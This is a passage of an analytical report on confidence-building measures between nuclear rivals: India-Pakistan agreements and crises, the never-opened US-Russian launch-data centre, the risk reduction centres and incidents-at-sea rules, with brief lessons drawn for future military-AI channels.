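On 9 March 2022, a missile from India crashed near Mian Channu, a city in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistani officials said it was unarmed, and one said it was possibly a BrahMos, a nuclear-capable cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Stimson Center memo identifies it as a BrahMos. Pakistan summoned India's envoy to protest. India did not explain the launch publicly until 11 March, when it issued a three-paragraph statement blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan called this explanation "simplistic" and demanded a joint investigation (Acharya 2022, *Missile misfire*).

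India investigated the accident alone. In August 2022 its air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. This differed from the explanation India had given in March, and Pakistan could not check either account. The Stimson Center memo quotes a description of the accident as the first inadvertent launch of a cruise or ballistic missile by one nuclear power onto another's territory.

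Besides their agreement on missile tests, India and Pakistan had others that might seem relevant. In 2007 they had agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear weapons accidents that could cause radioactive fallout or a risk of nuclear war. They also had a 1991 agreement on airspace violations and a hotline, in place on paper since 2004, between their foreign secretaries, the senior officials who run the two foreign ministries.

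| Measure | What it is for | The launch of 9 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile test agreement (2005) | Planned tests of ballistic missiles | Did not apply: this was a cruise missile, and nobody had planned a test |
| Nuclear weapons accidents agreement (2007) | Accidents with nuclear weapons | Probably did not apply: the missile was unarmed |
| Airspace agreement (1991) | Flights by military aircraft | Did not apply to a missile |
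| Foreign secretaries' hotline (2004) | Any urgent misunderstanding | Available on paper, but India's foreign secretary did not call |

The Stimson Center memo argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the 2005 agreement had covered cruise missiles. There are good reasons to extend the agreement, but this accident is not a strong one, because a maintenance crew that fires a missile by mistake cannot give three days' notice.

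A telephone call from India the same afternoon could have helped, even though it would not have proved that the launch was an accident. India instead said nothing for two days, which left Pakistani officials to work out for themselves why a missile had landed in their territory and strengthened the case of those who suspected a deliberate launch. The 2007 agreement requires the two countries to report some accidents promptly, but only those involving nuclear weapons. They had a telephone line for reporting other accidents, but were not obliged to use it.

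The accident involved a single missile in peacetime. Some of the Indian and Pakistani experts interviewed for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) thought that a similar technical incident during a crisis could easily spiral out of control.

### Nuclear lists, military exercises and a collision at sea

The oldest nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan dates from 31 December 1988, almost a decade before either country declared itself a nuclear power. They promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January they exchange lists of each one's latitude and longitude. Chronicle India's *Annual Exchange under India-Pakistan Nuclear Installations Pact* (2026) reports that they did so again in 2026. It was the 35th consecutive exchange since 1992, and the first since the two countries bombarded each other.

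Nobody verifies the lists. Analysts cited in the Stimson Center memo consider them incomplete and say they omit newly built facilities. A government that wanted to hide a site could leave it off the list, but it would then lose the promise that protects the site.

Another agreement, from 6 April 1991, covers military exercises. The Stimson Center's *Agreement between Pakistan and India on Advance Notice on Military Exercises* (1991) aims to prevent a crisis arising from "misreading of the other side's intentions". Land, naval and air forces should avoid holding major exercises close to each other, and the main force in any nearby exercise should not point towards the other country. Notice periods for major exercises range from 15 to 90 days. Under Article 10, warships should stay at least three nautical miles apart in international waters.

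On 15 September 2026 an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the northern Arabian Sea. Each government said the other had broken Article 10.

India says its ship was on a routine surveillance patrol in international waters when a Pakistani vessel approached it fast and steered unsafely, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) and other reports. Deccan Chronicle's *India Summons Pakistan Envoy over Naval Warship Collision in Arabian Sea* (2026) reports that India summoned Pakistan's chargé d'affaires and asked him to remind the authorities in Islamabad that all military units should take due care and respect the two countries' agreements.

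Pakistan says its navy had been holding an exercise, SEASPARK-26, inside its exclusive economic zone since 1 September. It says the Indian ship had tried repeatedly since 7 September to enter the exercise area, and caused the collision on the 15th by changing course dangerously. *India, Pakistan trade blame over naval collision* (Zhao, 2026) reported that Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned India's senior diplomat in turn and called the Indian manoeuvre "provocative and unacceptable".

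The two versions conflict less about the location than they seem to. A country's economic zone extends 200 nautical miles from its coast and its territorial waters only 12, so a ship can be in Pakistan's economic zone and in international waters at once. The versions do conflict about which ship steered into the other. Hussain (2026) reports in *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation* that neither government had released video or tracking data that might settle this.

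If two warships collide, at least one has broken the rule that keeps them three miles apart, but the rule alone is not enough to establish which. Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral, told Hussain that Article 10 has no rules for manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating incidents. He added that the two navies have no hotline and nothing like the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. Indian and Pakistani diplomats discussed a draft agreement on incidents at sea but never finished it.

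The dispute may fade, as one did in 2011 after ships from the same two navies collided in the Gulf of Aden. Each side blamed the other, then let the matter drop within weeks. Muhammad Shareh Qazi, a maritime analyst in Lahore, thought any real potential for escalation would have been apparent within days. Saeed was less sure, because the public in both countries had lived through a war scare sixteen months earlier. The 1991 agreement gave the two governments a common standard, which is better than none, but both used it only to support an accusation.

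### May 2025: the hardest test

The fighting in May 2025 was the most serious between India and Pakistan in decades. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs it from official briefings, press reports and satellite images, and repeatedly warns of false claims on both sides.

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries since 1960. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to terrorism, but did not strike military targets. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours.

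Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into India, while its military spokesmen denied it. India hit back at Pakistani air-defence radars and described its response as proportionate. Pakistanis who believed the denials saw India's strikes as an unprovoked attack on Lahore and Karachi. No notification measure could have corrected that impression, because Pakistan's military did not want to admit what it was doing.

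The worst fighting came on the night of 9 May, when Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases and India struck at least eleven sites with cruise missiles and other weapons. One of those sites was Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan the use of Pakistan's nuclear forces. The four-day conflict was the first in which India attacked Pakistan with cruise missiles, starting on 7 May, and the first in which Pakistan attacked India with conventional ballistic missiles. The 2005 agreement required no notice of these attacks because it covers only tests. By the ceasefire on 10 May, fewer than 200 people had died, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control.

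A good channel might have helped in one episode. At about 1:45 a.m., Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed on Indian soil. Clary finds no evidence of this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of an Indian strike. If the second explanation is right, Pakistani officers announced an ambiguous warning on television, and there is no report that they asked India about it.

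### Which channels the two sides used

Three direct lines existed, at least in principle. Just before the fighting, Pakistan appointed its intelligence chief as national security adviser, apparently to revive a dormant channel to his Indian counterpart. A Pakistani minister then said the two advisers were in contact, but the military corrected him, saying they had not spoken directly. The foreign secretaries' hotline does not appear in Clary's chronology. As of 2024, nobody had used it in any crisis, as far as outsiders could tell.

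That left the hotline between the directors-general of military operations (DGMOs), the officers who run each army's operations. Clary reconstructs the last day as follows, in Indian time:

- At about 8:30 a.m. the US State Department announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken with Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Munir seems to have agreed to seek a ceasefire in that call or soon afterwards.
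- At 9:15 the Pakistani DGMO rang his Indian counterpart, who did not answer. India says he was in meetings. Clary thinks it more likely that New Delhi was deciding what he should say.
- At 10:38, according to one Indian journalist, there was a brief conversation about Pakistani fears of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. The official Indian timeline does not include it.
- At about 11:30 Washington announced that Rubio had spoken with India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar.
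- Shortly after noon Pakistan repeated its request for a call, this time through its diplomats in New Delhi.
- At 1:15 p.m. the two officers spoke briefly, and at 3:30 they agreed to stop firing.
- At 5:25 President Trump announced the ceasefire. India confirmed it about half an hour later.

The hotline evidently carried the agreement, but it didn't produce the decision to stop fighting. Clary gives the United States a major role in that decision, along with the military pressure on Pakistan and both governments' reluctance to fight another round. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 former officials and experts from both countries for the British think tank BASIC, similarly concludes that political leaders have to choose a ceasefire before the two officers can work out its terms.

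Yet the line also let India accept a ceasefire while denying that anyone had mediated. India has insisted for decades that it settles its disputes with Pakistan without outsiders, and Jaishankar reportedly told Rubio that any proposal had to come through the established military channel. The American route also proved unreliable on details. Rubio announced that the two countries would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, and India promptly denied having agreed to either the talks or the site. No such dispute arose over what the two generals had agreed in their call at 3:30.

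The sources differ on how much the officers used the line before the last day. McClafferty's interviewees said that it stayed in use throughout the crisis, unlike in some earlier crises, when it went unused because each side feared that the other would use it to deceive. Clary documents calls only on 10 May. The reported conversation about Karachi would be the most interesting, because one side would have been asking the other about an attack it feared, but it also has the weakest evidence.

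The 1988 promise not to attack nuclear installations also held. Only three of McClafferty's interviewees credited it with keeping the conflict away from nuclear sites, and India already had good reason not to bomb a reactor or warhead store upwind of its own cities. There is little evidence for a rumour that India struck a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian Air Force denied it. Daryl Kimball's statement that India attacked nuclear-weapons-related infrastructure more likely refers to the airbases, some of which were near aircraft or missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons.

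India may have kept its promise and still frightened the people who control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani commanders had cause for alarm because the agreement protects nuclear facilities but not the airbases or command offices around them. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the nuclear arsenal. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was planned.

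### Do these agreements last because they ask so little?

*Indo-Pak CBMs* (2024), an article in Dawn by a former Pakistani foreign secretary, lists which measures were still working and which had lapsed. The agreements on missile tests, nuclear accidents and exercises were in operation, as were the military hotline and a line between the two coast guards. The Delhi–Lahore bus, two cross-border train services, trade across the Line of Control and the yearly meetings between border forces had all stopped. The measures still working mostly need an official to send a message now and then, while those that lapsed needed people or goods to cross the border, or officers to meet in person, which gave politicians something visible to cancel.

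Critics take this as proof that the surviving agreements matter little. The Stimson Center memo cites one assessment that the nuclear lists are "largely symbolic" and another that they have little practical meaning today. It adds that either government could drop any of these measures and lose almost nothing, and that none of them has prevented a crisis.

It is unfair to fault the agreements for not stopping a war over an attack on tourists. A notice of a missile test is meant only to keep the other side from mistaking the test for a strike. The agreements require so little that neither government gains anything by quitting, so the offices that handle the notices and lists are still there when relations are at their worst. The clearest example is the hotline, which cost almost nothing to maintain and which both governments needed on 10 May 2025.

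But an agreement that requires very little can also go unchanged for twenty years. The 2005 text provides for a yearly review, but according to the Stimson Center memo, the two countries' nuclear experts had last met in December 2012. Since 2005, cruise missiles have gone from a novelty to a weapon that India has fired at Pakistani airbases, and one Indian cruise missile has landed in Pakistan by accident. Neither development led to an amendment. A Pakistani official hoped in 2005 to move gradually towards broader commitments, but the two countries have reached only one more nuclear agreement since then, in 2007.

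The modest terms kept the two governments' original commitments in force but did nothing to help them add new ones. This would be a more serious weakness in an agreement about military software, which changes in months. The memo recommends reviving the talks and basing them permanently in nuclear risk reduction centres like the ones in Washington and Moscow.

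## Why was the US–Russian centre for sharing launch data never opened?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow only send each other messages. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to go further and open a single centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would watch launch data side by side. They never opened it, although they had run a small version in Colorado without trouble shortly before the agreement.

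### The temporary centre in Colorado

Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. In a missile warning system, a failure could produce a blank screen or a false warning of an attack. On 13 September 1999 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, and his Russian counterpart, Igor Sergeyev, agreed to set up a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado.

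Eighteen Russian military personnel worked there with American officers from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, according to a guide to the records at the Clinton Library. The American officers planned to show them US missile warning data. Kozaryn (1999) reported in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that Cohen also promised real-time information about other alarming events, such as airspace violations caused by computer faults. He spoke only of American data going to Russian observers, which was much simpler than an exchange.

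The date change caused no problems for anyone's nuclear forces, and both sides thought the arrangement worked well. But the officers never had to sort out a false alarm together, so the centre showed only that they could share a watch room. Most of the library's records on it are still closed, and little is public about what the Russians saw from day to day.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to share launch data permanently, but the talks stalled over technical details and stopped altogether in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. Sergeyev told Cohen that September that Kosovo had thrown relations "way back". Even so, the temporary centre opened 99 days after the two ministers signed. They had a deadline that neither government could postpone and an existing American base to house the centre.

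### What the two presidents agreed in June 2000

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each side would report launches detected by its own satellites and ground radars, including the other side's. A report on a ballistic missile would state the launch time and area, the general class of missile, the heading, the expected time and place of impact, and whether there had been one launch or several. Reports on space rockets would leave out the time and place of impact.

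If an American submarine test-fired a missile in the Pacific, the American report would give the time to the minute, the heading in whole degrees and the launch position to one minute of latitude and longitude, which is less than two kilometres. It would describe the missile as submarine-launched without naming the model or revealing which satellite or radar had detected it. Each side would process its data before sending it in "near real time, if possible", with no fixed limit in seconds.

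The two sets of data would be kept separate. A Pentagon official quoted in Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* said one room would hold a Russian display and an American display, which officers would compare by eye. Video links would eventually carry the displays to the two national warning centres.

Because both sides would report on the same launches, each would learn which ones the other had missed. If Russia failed to report an American test, American officers could suspect a gap in Russia's satellite coverage. Knowing about that gap would be as useful for planning an attack as for preventing a false alarm.

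The centre was to widen its coverage in three phases:

- In the first, each side would report launches of American and Russian intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and, with rare exceptions, their space rockets.
- The second would add the two countries' other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km.
- The third would bring in certain launches by other countries, including any that one side thought the other might misread.

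The 1995 Norwegian rocket would therefore have fallen under the third phase, although either side could have chosen to report such a launch earlier.

The memorandum provided for a staff of 16 Americans and 81 Russians. Only 19 of the Russians would manage the centre, watch the displays or maintain the computers and communications. The other 62 would be support staff, 50 of them in security. An American and a Russian head would have equal authority, and every shift would have two watch officers from each country.

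The governments had specified the number of kitchen staff (six) but had not yet agreed what those four officers should do about a possible false alarm if their screens showed conflicting data. Resolving "ambiguous situations" was one of the centre's three official purposes, but the governments left the procedure for a joint commission to settle later. The commission would normally meet twice a year.

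### From a one-year plan to an abandoned project

The centre was to occupy a former kindergarten in Moscow. The two governments would split the $7 million cost equally, and the planners hoped to finish it by June 2001. However, the memorandum the presidents signed in effect made the centre depend on two further agreements. Article 15 barred construction until the governments had agreed who would be liable for damage, and another article left taxes and customs duties for later.

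In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction, according to a story that Fox News reposted in 2015. He thought testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled this within two months. The story adds that American officials feared setting a precedent for projects elsewhere, and that work had slowed while the new Bush administration reviewed its policy towards Moscow. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reports that Admiral James Ellis of the US Navy later also blamed cost-sharing and liability.

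In autumn 2006 Washington and Moscow settled similar disputes over a more contentious project, the disposal of plutonium, and American officials hoped to reuse the terms for the centre. But in April 2007 two unnamed Russian officials told reporters that the centre's fate now depended on a US plan to station ten missile interceptors in Poland. Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports their explanation that Moscow would not want to reveal sensitive information about its warning system to a country that was deploying interceptors nearby. This surprised American officials, who knew only of "relatively minor" problems.

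Lawyers from the two countries were still negotiating in 2008, when they met for a day in Moscow, according to a leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The head of the Russian delegation, Alexander Bavykin, asked what damage the Americans were worried about. His American counterpart, John Arbogast, gave as examples a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that made a terrorist attack on the centre more harmful to its neighbours.

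By the end of the day, the Russian lawyers had provisionally agreed that neither government would sue the other and had accepted limited protection for American officials. They refused to protect American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law. Bavykin said his ministry could not defend immunity for private firms before the Russian parliament. The Americans expected most of the builders to be Russian subcontractors, whom the waiver would not have covered.

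The two sides had also still not settled the question of taxes, which affected the equal split of costs. One American lawyer pointed out that if contractors lost their tax exemption, the United States could pay more than Russia. The Russian side needed an answer from its finance ministry and could not promise one within two weeks.

Presidents Obama and Medvedev revived the project in July 2009 and again on 24 June 2010, when they promised that experts would meet soon. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) reports that officials who had first promoted the centre to support Russia's weak warning system by then saw it as a step towards cooperation on missile defence. The memorandum was due to expire on 4 June 2010, ten years after the signing, unless the two sides extended it.

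Tying the centre to missile defence gave it powerful new sponsors but made it depend on a much harder negotiation. Moscow feared that American interceptors could be aimed at its own missiles, and some members of Congress feared that the administration would give away secrets. In 2012 a commission proposed letting each country filter its radar and satellite data before sharing them. Stephen Hadley, a former US national security adviser, said each would tell the other what it was leaving out. Michael Turner, the chairman of a congressional subcommittee, refused to allow Russia any classified information about missile defence (The Moscow Times, 2012). The two governments made little further progress and, according to Alberque and colleagues, abandoned the project after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

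### Was the obstacle legal or political?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the failure to liability and taxes alone. Good evidence supports this for the early years. Article 15 made a liability agreement a condition of building the centre, American officials publicly gave the same explanation, and the 2008 cable, which was not written for publication, describes the two issues as an impediment since 2000.

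But the disputes over taxes and liability were not hard enough to explain a delay of more than ten years. The two governments opened the Colorado centre in a little over three months, and they settled the liability question for plutonium, which is far more dangerous than anything at the planned launch-data centre. The United States chose not to pay taxes as a matter of policy, because it wanted to avoid setting a precedent.

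Alberque and colleagues put more weight on politics. They write that the Bush administration cared more about missile defence than about reducing risks jointly with Russia, and that Moscow refused to carry out the companion agreement on launch notices while American missile defence work with NATO continued. The April 2007 interviews support this account, though the two officials interviewed were anonymous. Russia had earlier suspended the talks over Kosovo, an unrelated dispute.

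Missile defence is also only part of the explanation. Fourteen months after the warning about Poland, Russian lawyers were still negotiating over contractors, and Bavykin said it was important to have the centre working soon. He may have said this only to be polite, but his delegation made real concessions that day.

The most likely explanation is that the legal disputes first delayed construction, and neither government wanted the centre enough to compromise. The delay then made the project vulnerable to the disagreement over missile defence. If the two governments had settled the legal disputes in 2001, the centre might have opened, though Russia could still have closed it in 2007 or 2014.

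### The national offices that kept working

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also ended up with a smaller role than first proposed. In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for nuclear incidents, help manage crises and host talks on nuclear doctrine. The agreement of September 1987 kept only the secure message link. According to CIA reports cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), American negotiators had suggested further tasks, such as notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only.

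The American office opened in the State Department on 1 April 1988, with a direct line to the Soviet defence ministry. Most of its messages are notifications in formats the two countries agreed in advance. When a missile moves to another base, for example, an officer fills in the required details and sends them without asking a minister for permission. Staff at the other end translate the message and pass it to the agencies concerned. The two offices also exchange test messages every two hours. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, adds that the American office has two backup sites and is linked to Russia by both satellites and undersea cables.

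The two offices exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. New START, the arms treaty that expired in February 2026, later produced more than 25,000. The American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov these yearly figures for that treaty:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Russia | 1,035 | 941 | 854 | 825 | 677 | 891 |
| To Russia | 1,172 | 1,479 | 1,514 | 1,295 | 1,027 | 1,182 |

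Message traffic rose in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and collapsed only after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping that Russia would resume. In December 2023 American officials told Hammer that the year's messages from Russia would probably total less than a tenth of the 2019 number. The remaining notices mostly concerned missile launches. Both offices stayed staffed, and the test messages continued.

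Less evidence is available for the period since New START expired, and no message counts for 2026 are public. In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it still gives the United States launch notices on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state outlet RT. Those notices go through the two centres, so the line is presumably working. The centres have remained open since the treaty expired, but most of their work came from it, and American officers now learn far less from them about Russia's forces.

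The same offices can send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used these offices to tell Moscow about the alert and assure it that "This is not directed at Russia". Unlike Norway's notice in 1995, the message went directly to the Russian defence ministry.

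The American centre also handles warnings about software. The United States and Russia set up cyber notifications in 2013, and a separate European arrangement was first used in 2020, over the SolarWinds cyberattack. The centre counted only 26 cyber messages of both kinds from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START. The treaty set out exactly when an officer had to report a missile, but it is much harder to say when a software fault is serious enough to report, and easier to decide not to report it. The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents will face the same difficulty.

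### Do linked offices last longer than a shared building?

Linking offices in each rival's own country is easier than setting up a shared building. Each country pays for its own half, hires its own builders and works under its own law, so most of the questions that occupied Arbogast and Bavykin never come up. Neither country hosts foreign officers whom it could expel when relations turn bad. The longest-lasting arrangements between India and Pakistan have also been simple exchanges of messages.

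The Cooperative Airspace Initiative, which NATO and Russia built in the 2000s to help them spot hijacked airliners, complicates the argument. Radar stations from Norway to southern Russia sent data to coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow, which shared a picture of the air traffic. According to Alberque and colleagues, the system became operational in 2011, after years of technical and financial trouble, and the two sides practised intercepting a hijacked plane together. They abandoned it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

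| | Form | What the two sides shared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 centre | Joint, on a US base | Current American warning data | Ran for 27 days, as planned |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Joint, in Moscow | Processed warning data from both sides | Never opened |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Linked national offices | Written notices, mostly about each side's own forces | In use since 1988 |
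| Cooperative Airspace Initiative | Linked centres in Warsaw and Moscow | Current radar data on air traffic | Abandoned in 2014 |

The airspace centres were separate but linked, and they still closed after three years. The shared centre in Colorado worked, though it ran for less than a month. Four cases are too few to be sure, but what the two sides exchanged seems to matter at least as much as whether their officers worked in the same place. A launch notice reveals a plan that the sender has chosen to announce, while a continuous radar feed also reveals information about the radar itself. Such a feed also suggests a degree of partnership that politicians find hard to defend after an invasion.

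The surviving offices also had the advantage of treaties that required their messages, so neither government had to decide each year whether talking to the other was still worthwhile. Because an office for military AI would have no such treaty at first, linking it to a counterpart would not be enough to keep it busy.

### Would anyone have trusted the data?

Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2001 that the Moscow centre would fail even if it opened, because Russian officers would not rely on American information when tensions were high. A Cato Institute paper makes the same case and calls the centre "inherently ineffective". It recommends helping Russia repair its own warning satellites instead, because satellites had reassured leaders in three of the four false alerts it examines.

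The objection is strongest when the American screen is blank, because Russian officers would see the same thing whether Washington had launched nothing or was hiding an attack. Neither side would have to lie outright to mislead the other. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, noted that each could degrade or limit its data for security reasons, and the memorandum let both conceal which sensor had produced a report. A Russian officer who noticed a discrepancy could not easily tell whether it came from filtering, a fault or deception.

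A report that something *has* been launched is easier to believe. If the American display shows a rocket rising from a Norwegian island, Russian radar crews can compare its position and heading with their own track. Data on a third country's missile are more credible still, because the United States would usually have less reason to falsify them. Each side would also learn from years of ordinary tests what the other's reports normally look like, although honest reporting in peacetime does not guarantee honest reporting on the day of an attack.

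Time is also a problem. If the officers in Moscow needed five minutes to compare their screens, question each other and call their national warning centres, that would use up a sixth of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, and all of the shortest missile flights between India and Pakistan.

Defenders of such centres mostly value the regular communication they provide. Gottemoeller, a former senior US arms control official, and Zhukov argue that routine messages ensure that someone quickly answers and passes the information on, which matters most when an innocent action looks threatening. A joint centre would have added people who knew each other and could ask about an odd reading before it became an alarm, though the officers in Colorado had no false alarm to resolve. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's best example is the message of September 2001, but nobody knows whether Moscow would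 have misread the American alert without it. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

The Cato paper's outlook for China, India and Pakistan is more hopeful. The paper suggests joint centres for them that would use American and Russian sensors, so that the data would not come from the suspected attacker. That would address much of the distrust if all three governments regarded the United States and Russia as neutral. But India's aversion to outside mediation would be an obstacle, and even neutral data could arrive too late.

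## Have rival states shared safety methods, and could they do so for military AI?

Launch notices and warning data help a rival interpret a launch, while a shared safety protocol should make an accident less likely. The United States has tried such protocols for locking nuclear weapons, operating warships and guarding another country's arsenal. The clearest results came from the warship protocols, where each side could see how the other's ships behaved.

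### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The crew cannot arm the weapon until someone authorized to release it supplies the code, so a thief or a disobedient officer cannot use it as designed. In the early 1960s the United States kept many warheads in Europe, some for aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands or due to go there, whether for allied or American forces.

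The Kennedy administration also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the devices in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet officials could learn from the speech that the United States was fitting coded locks, and why. The administration withheld the circuit designs, the codes and the methods that stop someone from bypassing the lock.

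The evidence that the disclosure helped is circumstantial. The Soviet Union fitted locks to its weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers, and its engineers might have built the locks without the hint. Still, Washington gave up very little by sharing the idea, because knowing that a warhead has a lock does not help anyone build a better warhead.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that sharing safety methods with a rival depends on how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but more complex safeguards require practical knowledge that engineers teach each other in person, which takes years of trust-building. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the example of nuclear weapon locks that contact between specialists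 can make later cooperation possible.

Such contact can also outlast official cooperation. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but American and Chinese experts met at the centre again in July 2026, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks and helped host the meeting.

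### Rules for warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides staged mock attacks on ships. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* dates the first American proposal for talks to March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after repeated close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Moscow accepted the proposal in November 1970, and the two countries signed an agreement on 25 May 1972, after two rounds of talks.

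Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out its main rules:

- Ships near each other must stay well clear to avoid a collision. A ship that is watching another must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge.
- Ships must not hinder others that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies at sea.
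- Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and may not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side must warn sailors and pilots in advance of anything it does on the high seas that could endanger them.

The US and Soviet navies shared rules, signals and complaints. They did not tell each other where their ships were or what their weapons could do, and they kept following each other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the US Navy refused. Captains therefore had to judge each time what "well clear" meant. India and Pakistan set a fixed distance of three nautical miles, but each accused the other of breaking it after the September 2026 collision.

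American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review the past year's incidents, while India and Pakistan have no such meeting. Between meetings, the two navies sent complaints through naval attachés instead of the foreign ministries. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the Americans nearly postponed the 1980 meeting. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed.

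The head of the US Navy considered delaying the meeting in Moscow. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser at the Pentagon, objected that Moscow could then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He added that the meeting was the place to complain about such incidents. The delegation went on time and raised the incidents, but declined the lavish outings of earlier years. The Soviet officers repeatedly told their guests that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

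Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. In 1973, almost 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. Relations between the two governments were improving in those years, so the agreement cannot be the only reason for these results. Ramming recurred in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately struck two American warships off Crimea in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

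The responses to particular complaints are better evidence. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had objected. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's diplomacy, but he was describing changes that officers on both sides could observe at sea.

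The two navies were still holding these reviews seven years after Russia annexed Crimea, meeting in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). A year later, Winkler thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that they existed for just this sort of tension.

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They set up regular consultations on safety at sea in 1998, and several American admirals have since called for rules like those in the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposes the idea. Some of his reasons concern prestige, such as not wanting to treat China's navy as an equal, and the growth of that navy since 2012 has weakened them. His objection about which vessels an agreement would cover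 has held up better. He writes that most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not have covered. An AI agreement between two defence ministries could have the same gap if intelligence agencies or private contractors operate some of the systems.

### What Pakistan accepted and what it refused

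After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon or get help from someone inside the nuclear programme. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret effort to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money bought equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. It also paid to train Pakistani staff in the United States and for a training centre in Pakistan.

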